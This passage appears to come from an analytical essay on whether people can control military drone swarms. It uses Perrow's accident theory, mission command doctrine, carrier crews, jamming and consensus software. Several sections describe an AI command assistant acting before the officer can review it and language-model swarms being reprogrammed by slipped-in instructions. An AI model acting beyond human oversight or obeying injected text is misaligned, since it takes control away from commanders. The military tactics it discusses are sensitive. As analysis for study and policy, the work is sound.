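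Newer demonstrations are smaller or less fully documented. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures to soldiers. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flying a system that lets drones cooperate under one operator. According to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*, the Israeli company Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several drones. Ukrainian operators have coordinated at most about twenty-five drones in combat, so ratios of one operator to a hundred drones have so far been limited to training grounds.

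### Approving what the machine has already decided

Even with a working display, the commander does not see the battlefield directly. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) stresses that software has already filtered, combined and scored whatever an operator sees. An operator who must approve each important step is then judging the software's conclusions, often with little other information.

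In one example of this danger, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, ten days before the loss of the US Navy fighter described earlier. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had the authority to approve or withhold fire, and they approved. The missile killed both men in the Tornado.

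The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the weapons Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

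The crew had formal control but no independent evidence and very little time, so their approval added almost nothing to the computer's output. A swarm commander would often be in a weaker position, since many drones may need approval at once. If a hundred did and the commander spent ten seconds on each, the last would wait nearly 17 minutes. To avoid this delay, the commander would have to approve requests in batches, with even less thought about each.

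Longo describes how operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree, and adds that blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the system. Perrow similarly criticized accident investigations that ended with "operator error". An approval step could make a swarm look more centrally controlled than it is, because a person would be on record as approving every attack.

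Independent evidence, such as data from a separate radar or reports from soldiers on the ground, would put a commander in a much better position to overrule a drone. But checking a drone's data against that evidence takes time, and tight coupling leaves the least time where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### When the radio link fails

Centralized control requires orders and reports to get through. In the OFFSET exercise, they often did not, although nobody was jamming the radios. The vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the base station and lost contact inside buildings. At one point the position reports were at least 30 seconds old. A commander who kept giving orders anyway said later, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds.

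An enemy can make this much worse by transmitting noise on the swarm's frequencies at a moment of its choosing. If the noise blocks reports but not orders, the commander is directing the swarm on outdated information. If it blocks orders, the commander cannot control the swarm until the link returns, even if reports still arrive.

Under partial jamming, an order may reach only some of the drones. Suppose each of a hundred drones has an independent 99% chance of receiving an order to turn back. The chance that all of them receive it is only about 37%. If each drone's chance is 90%, the chance that all receive it is practically zero, and on average ten drones fly on while ninety turn back, perhaps colliding with them. An order that would keep the swarm coordinated if every drone received it can therefore disrupt the swarm instead. The drones could fill most of the gaps by passing the order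 from neighbour to neighbour, but they would also spread a false order sent by the enemy unless they could tell the two apart.

Engineers can make the commander's link to the drones harder to break. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), reporting an announcement by the American company Shield AI, describes a test in Oklahoma in which a large drone flew high up as a radio relay between a ground station and faster attack drones. When the direct signal to the attack drones was jammed, the large drone passed on their updated tasks. The relay keeps the commander in touch for longer, but all the other parts depend on it, which makes it an attractive target.

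Shield AI's software can also work without the link. The team loaded only a general plan before take-off, and in the air the software changed courses and reassigned targets among the drones without human involvement. This counters jamming effectively, but it takes those decisions away from the commander. Oktenli notes that engineers and commanders settle where a human makes decisions in a swarm when they design it, and that nobody can add a human decision afterwards. Once the link is gone, the only central control left is what people put into the software before the flight, such as a rule for what to do when contact is lost.

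*A review of human swarm interaction* identifies degraded communications as an area that needs more research. Jamming is fairly common in the wars where swarms would fly, so central control that depends on a good link will often be unavailable when it is needed.

### Setting only the purpose and the limits

Advocates of swarms can reply that a commander does not need to react within seconds, because the commander sets the mission's purpose and limits and leaves all faster decisions to the drones. On this view, most of the evidence above counts against micromanagement, not command.

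There is a good case for a commander who sets the swarm's purpose and gives few direct orders. One OFFSET commander found that prepared mission plans took fairly little work, while choosing vehicles by hand created the heavy load. Kolling and colleagues report an experiment in which operators did better by combining a highly autonomous mode with direct orders to parts of the swarm than with either alone. Drones also keep their purpose when communications are jammed, because it is already stored on board. Giving few orders also reduces the risk of disturbing the swarm with an order that comes too early.

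But a commander who only sets the swarm's purpose in advance does not provide the central response to faults that tight coupling was supposed to require. The swarm algorithm has to respond instead, and it can do so only in ways its designers foresaw. The same OFFSET commander also noted that the mission plans offered no real way to restructure them as new threats appeared, and that a single wrong signal at the start could have very bad consequences.

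The reply works best where the swarm is loosely coupled. Between waves, or while drones are dividing up a search area, the commander has time to revise the swarm's purpose, and nobody needs to react within a second. Anyone who gives the same reply about a dense formation is admitting that the commander does not supply centralized control during the seconds in which a fault spreads.

### AI at the command post

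Another reply is that software could give the commander the missing speed. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched a contest worth up to $100 million for software that would do part of this. The software should turn a commander's instructions, given by voice, text or touch, into action by machines from many manufacturers (DIU 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the military group running the contest with DIU, wanted people to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

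Leading AI companies entered the contest but disagreed about how far to go. The Decoder reports that OpenAI worked only on voice control, while Elon Musk's xAI worked on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed that Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. In November the Pentagon announced progress on the software, which it calls the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) repeats the official account, which puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations".

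Russia has a similar project, which Миронов (2026) describes in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса*, a report on a state news site. The operator speaks or types an order. The software recognises it, checks whether the available machines can carry it out, and divides the mission among several of them. The operator then confirms the start.

Even a system that only translates orders makes some of the decisions. If the officer says, "Search the valley, but stay away from the houses," the software has to decide how far away to stay, how many drones to send and what to do if the only clear route passes a farm. The officer can check these choices before confirming only if the software displays them and there is time to read them.

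Translation also does little for speed, since the officer must still notice the trouble and decide what to say. To restore the speed of central control, the AI has to take over more of the work:

| What the AI does | Who chooses the order | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Translates the commander's order | The commander, with details filled in by the software | The commander noticing, deciding and speaking |
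| Proposes an order | The software, subject to the commander's approval | The commander judging the proposal |
| Acts unless the commander objects | The software | Computing and the radio link |

An AI that proposes orders would save the commander the work of diagnosis. It could also calculate the best time to give an order, as Nagavalli and colleagues recommended. But the commander's approval would again be the slowest step, and the Tornado case shows that approval may add little when time is short.

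Only an AI that acts before the officer does can keep up with a dense formation. It would have an advantage over both the officer and the onboard rules because it could receive reports from all hundred drones and compare them within a fraction of a second. In the valley, it could detect that one drone's reported position disagreed with what its neighbours' cameras showed, and instruct the others to ignore that drone. In the fastest version of the earlier example, a disturbance reaches 21 of the hundred drones in half a second, so an order at that point could still save most of the swarm.

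Perrow's premise that tightly coupled systems need centralized control does not require the controller to be a person. An AI with a full view and a fast response might supply that control better than any officer could, at least while its link to the drones holds. But it would bring its own dangers. *LLM2Swarm* (2024), a study of robot swarms run through language models, warns that nobody can guarantee such a swarm will behave as intended, because a language model's answers are partly random.

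The study also raises the question of whether a user, or even another robot, could reprogram the robots by slipping instructions into the text the model reads. An enemy who did this at the command post would affect every drone at once. The assistant would also add a part to the system that could interact with the swarm's rules in ways neither set of engineers had foreseen. For example, it might send a correct order to drones that were still adjusting to the previous one.

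Donovan insisted that the human must always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. With an AI that acts within half a second, that understanding can only come afterwards. Central control would then lie with the software and the people who chose its goals and decided when it may act alone. The officer would formally remain in command but would learn of an order only after the drones had carried it out.

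## Whether central orders and local execution can be combined

Perrow doubted that an organization could be centralized and decentralized at once. Armed forces generally believe they manage it by having senior commanders decide what to achieve and the people closest to the fight decide how. If they are right, and engineers can build a swarm that works the same way, people could control the swarm well even if it were both complex and tightly coupled.

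### The US Air Force formula

The US Air Force sums up its approach as "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution". This wording replaced "centralized control, decentralized execution" when the service rewrote its basic doctrine, as it announced in *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*. A later revision under General David Allvin, announced in *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force*, builds on the new wording.

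The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) defines the three parts. Under centralized command, one senior officer is responsible for planning and directing the whole air effort. Under distributed control, that officer delegates some of the planning and coordination to commanders elsewhere. Under decentralized execution, those nearest the fight make the tactical decisions. The formula is based on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how.

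The Air Force's examples include a wing of American aircraft that flew from Turkey during the 1991 Gulf War under Brigadier General Lee Downer. Headquarters gave Downer three broad tasks in northern Iraq: attack the air bases, tie down the ground forces near the Turkish border, and hit nuclear, biological and chemical sites. Downer's staff worked out the rest, and the wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. Headquarters still occasionally ordered a particular mission.

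This organization was both centralized and decentralized, but about different decisions, because headquarters chose the tasks and Downer chose the methods. Perrow's premise is harder to escape when the same decision has to be both centralized and decentralized. The wing also had a lot of slack. It planned its attacks four to seven days ahead and had a large area mostly to itself, so a mistake by the wing could hardly have disrupted the rest of the campaign. Perrow would have put it in the loosely coupled part of his chart, where he saw no dilemma.

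The Air Force excludes missions that need consistency and uniformity, such as nuclear operations, from mission command. It also allows commanders to keep decisions to themselves when subordinates lack the knowledge or awareness to make them. Perrow put nuclear weapons accidents in his dangerous category of complex, tightly coupled systems, so at least one of the Air Force's exceptions is a case where, under his theory, combining central orders with local execution should fail.

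### Shared information and separate authority

Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, argues from Perrow's own theory in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* that commanders need not choose between centralization and decentralization. Galey recommends coupling information tightly, so that everyone works from the same picture, and coupling authority loosely, so that subordinates can act without asking permission.

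The first example is Britain's air defence in 1940. Radar stations and observers reported to a network of control rooms, and commanders throughout the system soon had the same picture of an incoming raid. The sector stations then launched and directed their own fighters without waiting for London. Galey adds an example of attack, the Allied air campaign over Normandy in 1944, because defence may be easier to organize. Planners set the campaign's priorities centrally, but once it began, local commanders redirected fighter-bombers as German units moved.

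This is a better answer to Perrow than the formula alone, because it gives people on the spot the wider view they usually lack. But Galey and Perrow mean somewhat different things by "coupling". Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers distinguish several kinds, including time, control and information coupling. Galey wants to loosen control coupling, so that a sector station does not have to wait for approval, while Perrow was concerned largely with time and slack. Two fighter squadrons fifty miles apart have slack between them whoever gives the orders, but two drones ten metres apart have very little, even if each is free to act.

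Tightly coupled information can also be dangerous. In the valley, the drone beside the pylon crashed because it used a false position that another drone had shared. The British system had filter rooms, where people compared and reconciled radar reports before passing them on. A swarm has no equivalent unless engineers build one in.

Galey also warns that headquarters will be tempted to hold on to decisions when a plan depends on exact timing, and recommends plans whose parts depend less on one another. The drones in a dense formation depend closely on one another, so Galey would presumably give the same advice as Perrow, to loosen the coupling.

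### Building the formula into drones

Enloe wants engineers to design swarms around the Air Force formula. Neither a drone light show nor a swarm whose drones depend on constant messages would meet that standard. Enloe's model is the human pilot, who can follow a coastline after losing GPS and needs no order to avoid hitting the formation leader. A drone with inertial navigation (which estimates position from the drone's own movements), a map and an altimeter could similarly navigate on its own after losing GPS.

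Enloe distinguishes a complex system, whose parts are useless on their own, from a "system of systems", whose parts can each work independently. A Reaper drone, its missile, its ground station and the radio link between them make up one system. Several Reapers flying together are a system of systems. People can shape the group's behaviour without steering each drone, by changing how many drones fly, how much fuel they may use, how they manoeuvre, or which borders they must not cross. The commander could still redirect the swarm in flight. Enloe accepts that execution would be less precise but thinks this may not matter in war.

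The proposal loosens an important connection between each drone and its base, but does less about the connections between drones. Each car on a motorway could finish its journey without the others, yet a hundred of them can still pile up in fog. Enloe's flocking rules connect drones more tightly than cars in traffic, because they make each drone respond to its neighbours all the time.

Enloe also expects each drone to take "mission-type orders", which in Air Force usage state a purpose and leave the method open. A flocking drone can receive a destination, a border and some weights, but nothing in its rules represents why it is going there. The officer and the engineers have already turned the purpose into those settings.

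### A swarm with no central controller

Some advocates think a swarm should have no centre. Laird (2026), in *Weaponized Skies and Seas*, compares a conventional force to a brain, which an enemy can kill with one blow, and a swarm to the Hydra of Greek myth, which survives losing heads. Designers can plan for heavy losses if the mission can still succeed after the enemy has shot down up to 90% of the drones.

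Bates and Quick imagine a battle between two groups of 500 drones. Blue's drones fly scripted formations under one human operator. Red's drones jointly assess the situation and assign one drone to each target. They keep a shared picture over short-range links even while the enemy jams their connection to headquarters. Unlike Blue, Red can adapt as a group to unexpected events. Bates and Quick call a central controller a "single point of failure" and want control spread across many drones that decide together.

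The best case that a swarm can escape Perrow's dilemma probably combines a commander who sets the purpose beforehand with drones that share what they know. Every drone would then have the view of the whole that Perrow expected only from the top. The group would give the single coordinated response that tight coupling requires, but would decide on it where the trouble was. A human organization struggles to do this because people at the top and bottom have different information and cannot all confer within a second, whereas computers might be able to share information and confer that quickly.

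How well this would work depends on how the drones agree. Bates and Quick recommend "consensus-based" software, like the software that keeps copies of data consistent across a large data centre. The usual methods require more than half the members to agree on each decision. In a swarm of 500, that is 251 drones, so the swarm can lose 249 at once and still decide. If jamming splits the swarm into groups of 260 and 240, only the larger group can still make decisions, and if it splits the swarm into three roughly equal groups, none of them can.

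This rule makes Laird's 90% harder to achieve. If 450 of the 500 drones were lost at once, the 50 survivors could not form a majority. If the losses came gradually, the remaining drones could keep agreeing to remove the missing ones from the roster, and the number needed for a majority would shrink. The engineers could instead let any group remove the drones it cannot hear, but then two groups separated by jamming might each act as if it were the whole swarm.

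The drones can also agree on a shared picture that is false. Some consensus methods tolerate members that send contradictory messages, as long as fewer than a third do so, or at most 166 of the 500. But a drone with a faulty receiver may consistently send every other drone the same wrong position. The method then works as designed, and all 500 drones accept the error. Laird recommends exploiting this weakness to attack a swarm, by "poisoning shared data".

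Drones also need time to reach agreement. In one outdoor trial, a single collision check took about half a second, and consensus usually needs more than one round of messages. Consensus is fast enough for choosing targets, but probably too slow for neighbouring drones that are about to collide.

Practical experience with leaderless swarms is scarce. Even Laird's main example, Operation Spider's Web, relied on people for planning, legal oversight and adapting to events, as Laird acknowledges.

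### Crews that change who decides

There is much more experience of people combining the two kinds of control. In a 1991 study of high reliability organizations, the political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the same people working under three patterns of authority, drawing on research aboard two American aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, among other places. In routine periods, people followed rank and written procedure. When aircraft had to land in quick succession, the crew shifted to a high-tempo pattern, in which people deferred to whoever had the skill for the job, and seniors might take direction from juniors. In an emergency, everyone took a role the crew had rehearsed for that kind of emergency.

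According to Dulac and colleagues, these researchers also reported that even the lowest-ranking seaman could abort a landing. The researchers reported that at least three people ultimately controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and that the officer in charge of flight operations oversaw them. They also reported that anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they solved it or someone better able to solve it took over.

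This counts against Perrow's premise, but not decisively. By SINTEF's standard, which counts drills as centralization, the crews were decentralized at high tempo and centralized in emergencies, so they mostly alternated between the two. Alternating is enough for an organization whose situations each call for one or the other, but Perrow's dilemma is about situations that call for both at once.

In a 1987 paper, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, the organizational psychologist Karl Weick proposed a way to combine central and local control. Using examples from air traffic control and NASA, he argued that organizations should delegate responsibility and share stories about how their systems can go wrong. People who have absorbed the same assumptions tend to act compatibly without supervision, so the culture centralizes the premises while leaving people free to make their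 own decisions. Perrow's 1977 paper on bureaucracy relied on a similar mechanism, but with managers controlling the premises. *Doing No Harm*, by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, later applied the idea to hospitals and described a culture of safety as one that singles out the premises that matter for safety.

Weick added a condition that matters for swarms. As technology becomes more complex, the people running it must also become more complex, so that together they can recognize more of the ways it might fail.

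### Were the crews' systems tightly coupled?

Leveson and colleagues reply that the organizations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled, so their success is weak evidence about Perrow's dilemma. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that hardly interact, limits the handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay aircraft, send them elsewhere or cancel the day's flying. On complexity, La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. The technology of air traffic control and carriers had changed little for decades.

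The reply also covers the most striking example, the seaman who can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that the seaman may stop a landing but may not order one. Stopping a landing leads to a safe state because the sky around a carrier is usually almost empty, so the seaman does not need to know what else is going on. At a busy airport, where abandoned landings have led to near misses, the same local decision requires a wider view.

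Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that owning a problem works only in loosely coupled systems, where one person's solution is unlikely to cause trouble elsewhere. They contrast this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their decisions would combine.

Much of this is persuasive, particularly about air traffic control, which Perrow also thought had become less tightly coupled. The criticism of how researchers identified these organizations is also sound. Under one definition, by Karlene Roberts, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a failure is conceivable at every second of a hazardous activity. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organization could have a disaster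 every day and still qualify.

But their treatment of carriers is not quite consistent. They write that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, and also that carriers are safe because they are loosely coupled. Either claim alone would weaken the case for high reliability organizations. They also suggest that reliability suffers in combat and cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner. The Vincennes was a cruiser, so the case is weak evidence about carriers, though it is quite relevant to crews who have to decide whether to use weapons under stress.

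The recovery of the Snorre A platform in 2004 is a harder case for Perrow, because SINTEF argues that both complexity and tight coupling were crucial there. As gas rose through the sea, the platform manager sent the non-essential staff away by helicopter and decided to try to control the well. The crew had too little drilling mud, so they experimented with water and two minerals until they had 160 cubic metres of a heavy and thick enough mixture. After an hour with no gas detected on the platform, the manager decided to restart the main power, and an experienced electrician found a way to do it with the least risk of a spark. When the pressure in the well fell to zero at 10:22 in the morning, only eight to ten cubic metres of the mud remained.

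One person with a view of the whole platform made the main decisions, and people with special knowledge improvised ways to carry them out. That looks very much like central orders and local execution in the kind of system Perrow thought nobody could control well. But the crew only narrowly succeeded, and a single success does not show that the method is dependable. The crew also had hours to act, whereas people commanding a dense swarm would have seconds, and software would have to do most of the improvising.

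### Shared code in place of shared training

An advocate of drone swarms could argue that a swarm achieves the shared premises Weick wanted better than any crew, because an engineer can load the same premises into a hundred drones in an afternoon, and none of the drones will lose them or skip steps. Sailors need years to absorb a common way of working, and some never do.

The argument that central orders and local execution can be combined is strong for drilled responses. Leveson and colleagues say that, apart from decoupling a system's parts, the usual way to make fast local decisions safe is to work out the right response for the whole system and train everyone to give it. Software produces such responses more uniformly than training can. For example, drones that meet head-on can all follow a fixed rule for which way to swerve.

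Shared code provides much less of the variety that Weick asked for than a human crew does. The three people responsible for the arresting gear may have different experience and worries, so one may catch what the others miss, whereas three copies of one program will all miss the same things. Dulac and colleagues note that most accidents involving software come from a misunderstanding about what it was supposed to do. In those cases the program did what its programmers intended, so adding copies would not have helped. People can also repeat one mistake on every backup. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because the mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs.

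Stories are also hard to replace. A sailor who hears how another crew nearly lost an aircraft may recall it months later in a situation that is only loosely similar. After a near miss, engineers can update the code on every drone in a swarm at once, which is faster than a story spreads. But they have to find the near miss first, and if no rule flagged it as unusual, the evidence may remain in a flight log that nobody reads.

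### Orders that no longer fit

Mission command depends on subordinates who can tell when an order has stopped making sense. The U.S. Air Force expects them to show "disciplined initiative" when orders no longer fit the situation or when something unforeseen happens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb's helicopter crews were told, in effect, only to "go help Americans". They could work on that order for a week, flying medical and rescue teams into places where dust had grounded police and civilian helicopters, because they already had a good idea of what helping would involve.

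Suppose the hundred drones are searching the valley for a missing patrol, and the patrol walks into camp. A helicopter crew that heard this on the radio would turn for home. The drones will keep searching until their batteries run low, unless their order included a condition for stopping. Engineers can write such conditions for obvious cases, such as finding the patrol or reaching a time limit. They are less likely to think of every reason a search might become pointless or harmful. For example, refugees might enter the valley and run from the drones' noise towards a minefield.

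A language model on board might do better, since it could compare the stated purpose with new reports, but jamming could block those reports. People who are cut off have the same problem. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he did not believe the leaflets announcing that the Second World War was over. The Air Force recognizes this problem and recommends mission-type orders mainly when the assumptions behind them are likely to hold throughout the mission. They usually would during a twenty-minute search, but the risk that they fail is much greater for a weapon that circles for hours.

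Even people who notice an order is wrong may be unable to change it. When American B-52s bombed Hanoi in December 1972, planners in Nebraska sent successive raids in from the same direction at the same altitude, and forbade evasive manoeuvres on the bombing run. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers. The crews knew the orders were contributing to the losses, but headquarters disregarded their reports.

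Those crews had less freedom than mission command is supposed to give, but they still understood the problem in ways their superiors could have used. A swarm that attacked in waves along one route might lose drones to the same guns each time. Its software could report where drones lost contact, but a person at the command post or another program would have to work out what those positions meant before the next wave left.

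### Changing patterns within a swarm

Software could imitate the carrier crews' three patterns of authority fairly closely:

| Pattern | Who decides in a crew | Closest equivalent in a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | People with rank, following written procedures | The commander assigns areas and tasks |
| High tempo | Whoever has the most skill for the job | The drones share out tasks among themselves |
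| Emergency | Everyone, in rehearsed roles | Each drone follows a fixed avoidance rule |

A drone can switch from one pattern of control to another in a fraction of a second, and it has no status to lose by doing so. The Air Force wants authority to pass quickly up and down the chain of command as conditions change, and a swarm should be able to do this faster than any staff of officers.

A swarm that switches between central and local control has to recognize when to switch, and its members have to do so together. Suppose the commander's post sends a signal every second, and a drone that misses three in a row treats the link as lost and starts choosing its own tasks. If each signal has a 20% chance of getting lost, a drone will miss any given three in a row 0.8% of the time. Among a hundred drones with independent losses, the chance that at least one misses those three signals is about 55%.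 So some drones would repeatedly switch to choosing their own tasks while the rest still followed the commander.

Requiring ten missed signals would make such false alarms extremely rare, but drones that really were cut off would wait ten seconds before acting on their own. Drones could also check with their neighbours before switching, which should help unless the jamming is local. A carrier crew has the same problem in principle, but its members can see and hear much of what the others are doing and have practised the change together.

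The high-tempo pattern also differs between carriers and swarms in a way the table doesn't show. On a carrier, authority moves to the person who knows most about the job. Identical drones all have the same skills, so authority can move only to the drone with the best information or position. This is useful when one drone can see an obstacle that the others can't, but less useful when none of them can interpret the problem.

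### Letting a drone abort

The abort rule is probably the aircraft carrier practice that transfers best to drone swarms. Engineers could allow any drone to call off an attack but none to start one. A drone whose camera showed something unexpected near the target could abort without a view of the whole battle, because not firing is the safe choice if the hazard is hitting the wrong people.

It matters whether a drone can abort the whole attack or only its own part. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 100 has an independent 1% chance of aborting for no good reason. If one drone's abort stopped the whole swarm, about 63% of attacks would be called off needlessly. If each drone could abort only its own part, the swarm would lose one drone's contribution per attack on average, which it can usually tolerate.

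Holding fire can also be dangerous. In March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery was shelling French soldiers of the United Nations force near Bihac. NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but a UN official took several hours to authorize an attack. Many soldiers were injured in the meantime, and the attack never took place. A swarm defending people under fire could allow similar harm by aborting too readily.

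A drone in a dense formation may have no safe direction to move. If it stops, the drone behind may hit it, and if it climbs, it may enter the path of a drone above. Giving each drone the authority to break formation would help only if the formation left it room to move safely.

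## Whether limits on the swarm remove the conflict

A drone can break formation safely only if it has room, and engineers can provide that room by letting fewer drones fly close together. This loosens the coupling between drones, which is Perrow's remedy. His example in *Normal Accidents* is air traffic control, which uses separation rules and narrow routes.

Airliners under radar control must often stay at least five nautical miles apart. If one airliner follows another at that distance and gains on it by 60 knots, the controller has five minutes to notice and tell one of the pilots to change speed. The rule loosens the coupling by giving the controller this time. Fixed routes reduce complexity, because controllers know beforehand where aircraft can meet. But the spacing limits capacity, since aircraft flying five miles apart at 150 knots can land only once every two minutes.

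Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) generalizes this remedy by contrasting tightly integrated organizations with networks of modules. Modules keep a failure from spreading, and engineers can test each one separately. His example is the 19th-century American textile industry. New England's mills were huge and very efficient, but a fire, a flood or a downturn could ruin them. Philadelphia's industry was just as large but consisted of small firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. In a swarm, the equivalent of a small firm would be a cell, a group of drones that exchange messages only with one another.

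### Ten cells instead of one grid

Suppose engineers divide the hundred drones of the earlier example into ten cells, each a two-by-five block, with no links between cells. A disturbance that starts in one corner of a block travels four steps along it and one across to reach the farthest drone. At ten messages a second, this takes half a second. The disturbance can't spread to the other ninety drones, even if no human intervenes.

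| | One grid of 100 | Ten cells of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between adjacent drones | 180 | 130 |
| Pairs that can affect each other, directly or through other drones | 4,950 | 450 |
| Time for a disturbance to reach the last drone it can affect | 1.8 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Drones it can reach | 100 | 10 |

The engineers have cut only 50 of the 180 links, but a disturbance now reaches a tenth as many drones. Although the coupling inside each cell is as tight as before, and half a second is still far too short for a commander to respond, the swarm can now survive the commander's absence. Complexity also falls, because ten drones, the number used in the outdoor flights near Bordeaux, are few enough to test together.

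Cutting the messages is not enough, because a drone knocked out of its own cell can still fly into the next one. At 15 metres per second it crosses a 50-metre gap in just over three seconds, which is enough time for software to react but not for a person. To give the commander ten seconds, the gap has to be 150 metres. With drones ten metres apart, the original grid covers 90 by 90 metres. Ten cells with 150-metre gaps, in two columns of five, cover 650 by 230 metres, about 18 times the area.

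The larger drawback is that the swarm fights less effectively. If a defence can shoot down twenty drones before it has to reload, eighty of a hundred get through when they all arrive together, but none do when the cells arrive one at a time and the defence can reload between them. The commander can restore much of the mass, without any messages between cells, by giving them separate routes and a common arrival time. But the cells then converge at the target, where the gaps between them shrink and a mistake is hardest to undo.

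Cells also cannot cover for one another's losses without the commander. If an enemy destroys four cells that were each searching a tenth of the valley, 40% of the valley goes unsearched, whereas a single swarm could have spread its sixty surviving drones over the whole area. The commander can send other cells to fill the gap, which takes a minute or two, but a search can usually wait that long. Cells therefore leave the commander with less urgent decisions, which a person has time to make.

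Dividing the swarm into cells does not protect against an error in shared software. The flaw in the earlier example would still make all hundred drones err together in one mission out of a hundred, whether they fly as one grid or ten cells. Separate cells may even make the error more convincing. A commander who sees ten cells report the same enemy vehicle could easily take this as ten independent confirmations, even though the same software error produced all ten reports.

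### Varying the software

Giving the drones different software makes a shared error less likely to affect the whole swarm, but somewhat more likely to affect part of it. Suppose five cells carry one target-recognition program and five carry another, and each program has an independent 1% chance of being wrong for the whole mission. Compared with using a single program, the chance that all hundred drones err falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least fifty err rises from 1% to about 2%, because either program could be wrong.

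Engineers could instead put both programs on every drone and let the drone attack only if the programs agree. A drone would then attack the wrong target only if both programs were wrong. But if each program independently misses 10% of real targets, the drone will miss 19%.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the programs fail independently. Two teams that work from the same specification, or train their programs on the same pictures, can easily make the same mistake. Varied software reduces common-mode failures only to the extent that its makers worked from different assumptions. It also costs more, since the force has to test and update two programs instead of one.

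### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

Some limits are useful even when nobody can prevent a failure. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the amount of harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends partly on how much ammunition the weapon carries, how fast it attacks and how far it can travel. Because identical weapons tend to share flaws, Scharre adds up the damage potential of all those in use at once.

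A limit on the number of attacks is the simplest way to cap that total. If each of the ten cells may attack only twice before it needs new permission, a shared flaw can cause at most twenty wrong strikes instead of a hundred. When there is no such flaw, the same rule means that drones return with most of their warheads unused.

Limits on area and time give a swarm fewer chances to go wrong. Scharre points out that a weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces per encounter will hit them hundreds of times if it encounters them millions of times in a campaign. The number of encounters grows roughly with the area a swarm covers and the time it spends there, so halving both cuts encounters to about a quarter. A short mission in a small area also gives the swarm less time to meet something its designers had not foreseen, which reduces complexity a little but does not loosen the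 coupling between drones.

Confining a swarm to a well-chosen area can also prevent an accident from becoming a catastrophe. Perrow observed that catastrophes are rare because many conditions have to coincide. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there. A commander who deliberately keeps a swarm away from villages removes one of those conditions.

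Enemies can exploit these limits. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a five-kilometre box in seven and a half minutes, and the drones must then let it go. An enemy who learns the usual time limit can hide until it runs out.

### Permission to attack and the lost link

The rule that any drone may abort its own part of an attack, which resembles a rule on aircraft carriers, can be combined with a rule that only the commander may authorize an attack. Waiting for approval adds a pause before weapon release, which nobody can reverse, and so loosens the coupling at that step. Grouping drones into cells makes this more practical. If the commander spends ten seconds on each approval, ten cells take less than two minutes, compared with nearly 17 minutes for a hundred separate drones. However, some targets disappear during the pause, and an enemy who works out which sights make drones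 abort can display them on purpose.

The rule depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, so designers have to decide in advance what the drones do without it. Scharre distinguishes three policies:

| Policy when contact is lost | Attacks | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets a person has already authorized | Jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets a person has already authorized | Limited, proportionate lethal force |
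| Fail-deadly | New targets that no person has approved | Lethal force |

Only the first two are compatible with reserving attack decisions for the commander. Under either, an enemy who jams the link also protects every target not yet approved. Scharre suggests reducing this loss by putting controllers in nearby vehicles, because short-range links are harder to jam. Fail-dangerous drones are harder to shoot down, but they bring back a little complexity, since two friendly cells that lose contact might mistake each other for attackers.

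Drones that all turn back at once may also collide. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving each cell its own height and route home, as air traffic controllers do for aircraft, but predictable routes make the drones easier to ambush.

### Searching for unsafe orders

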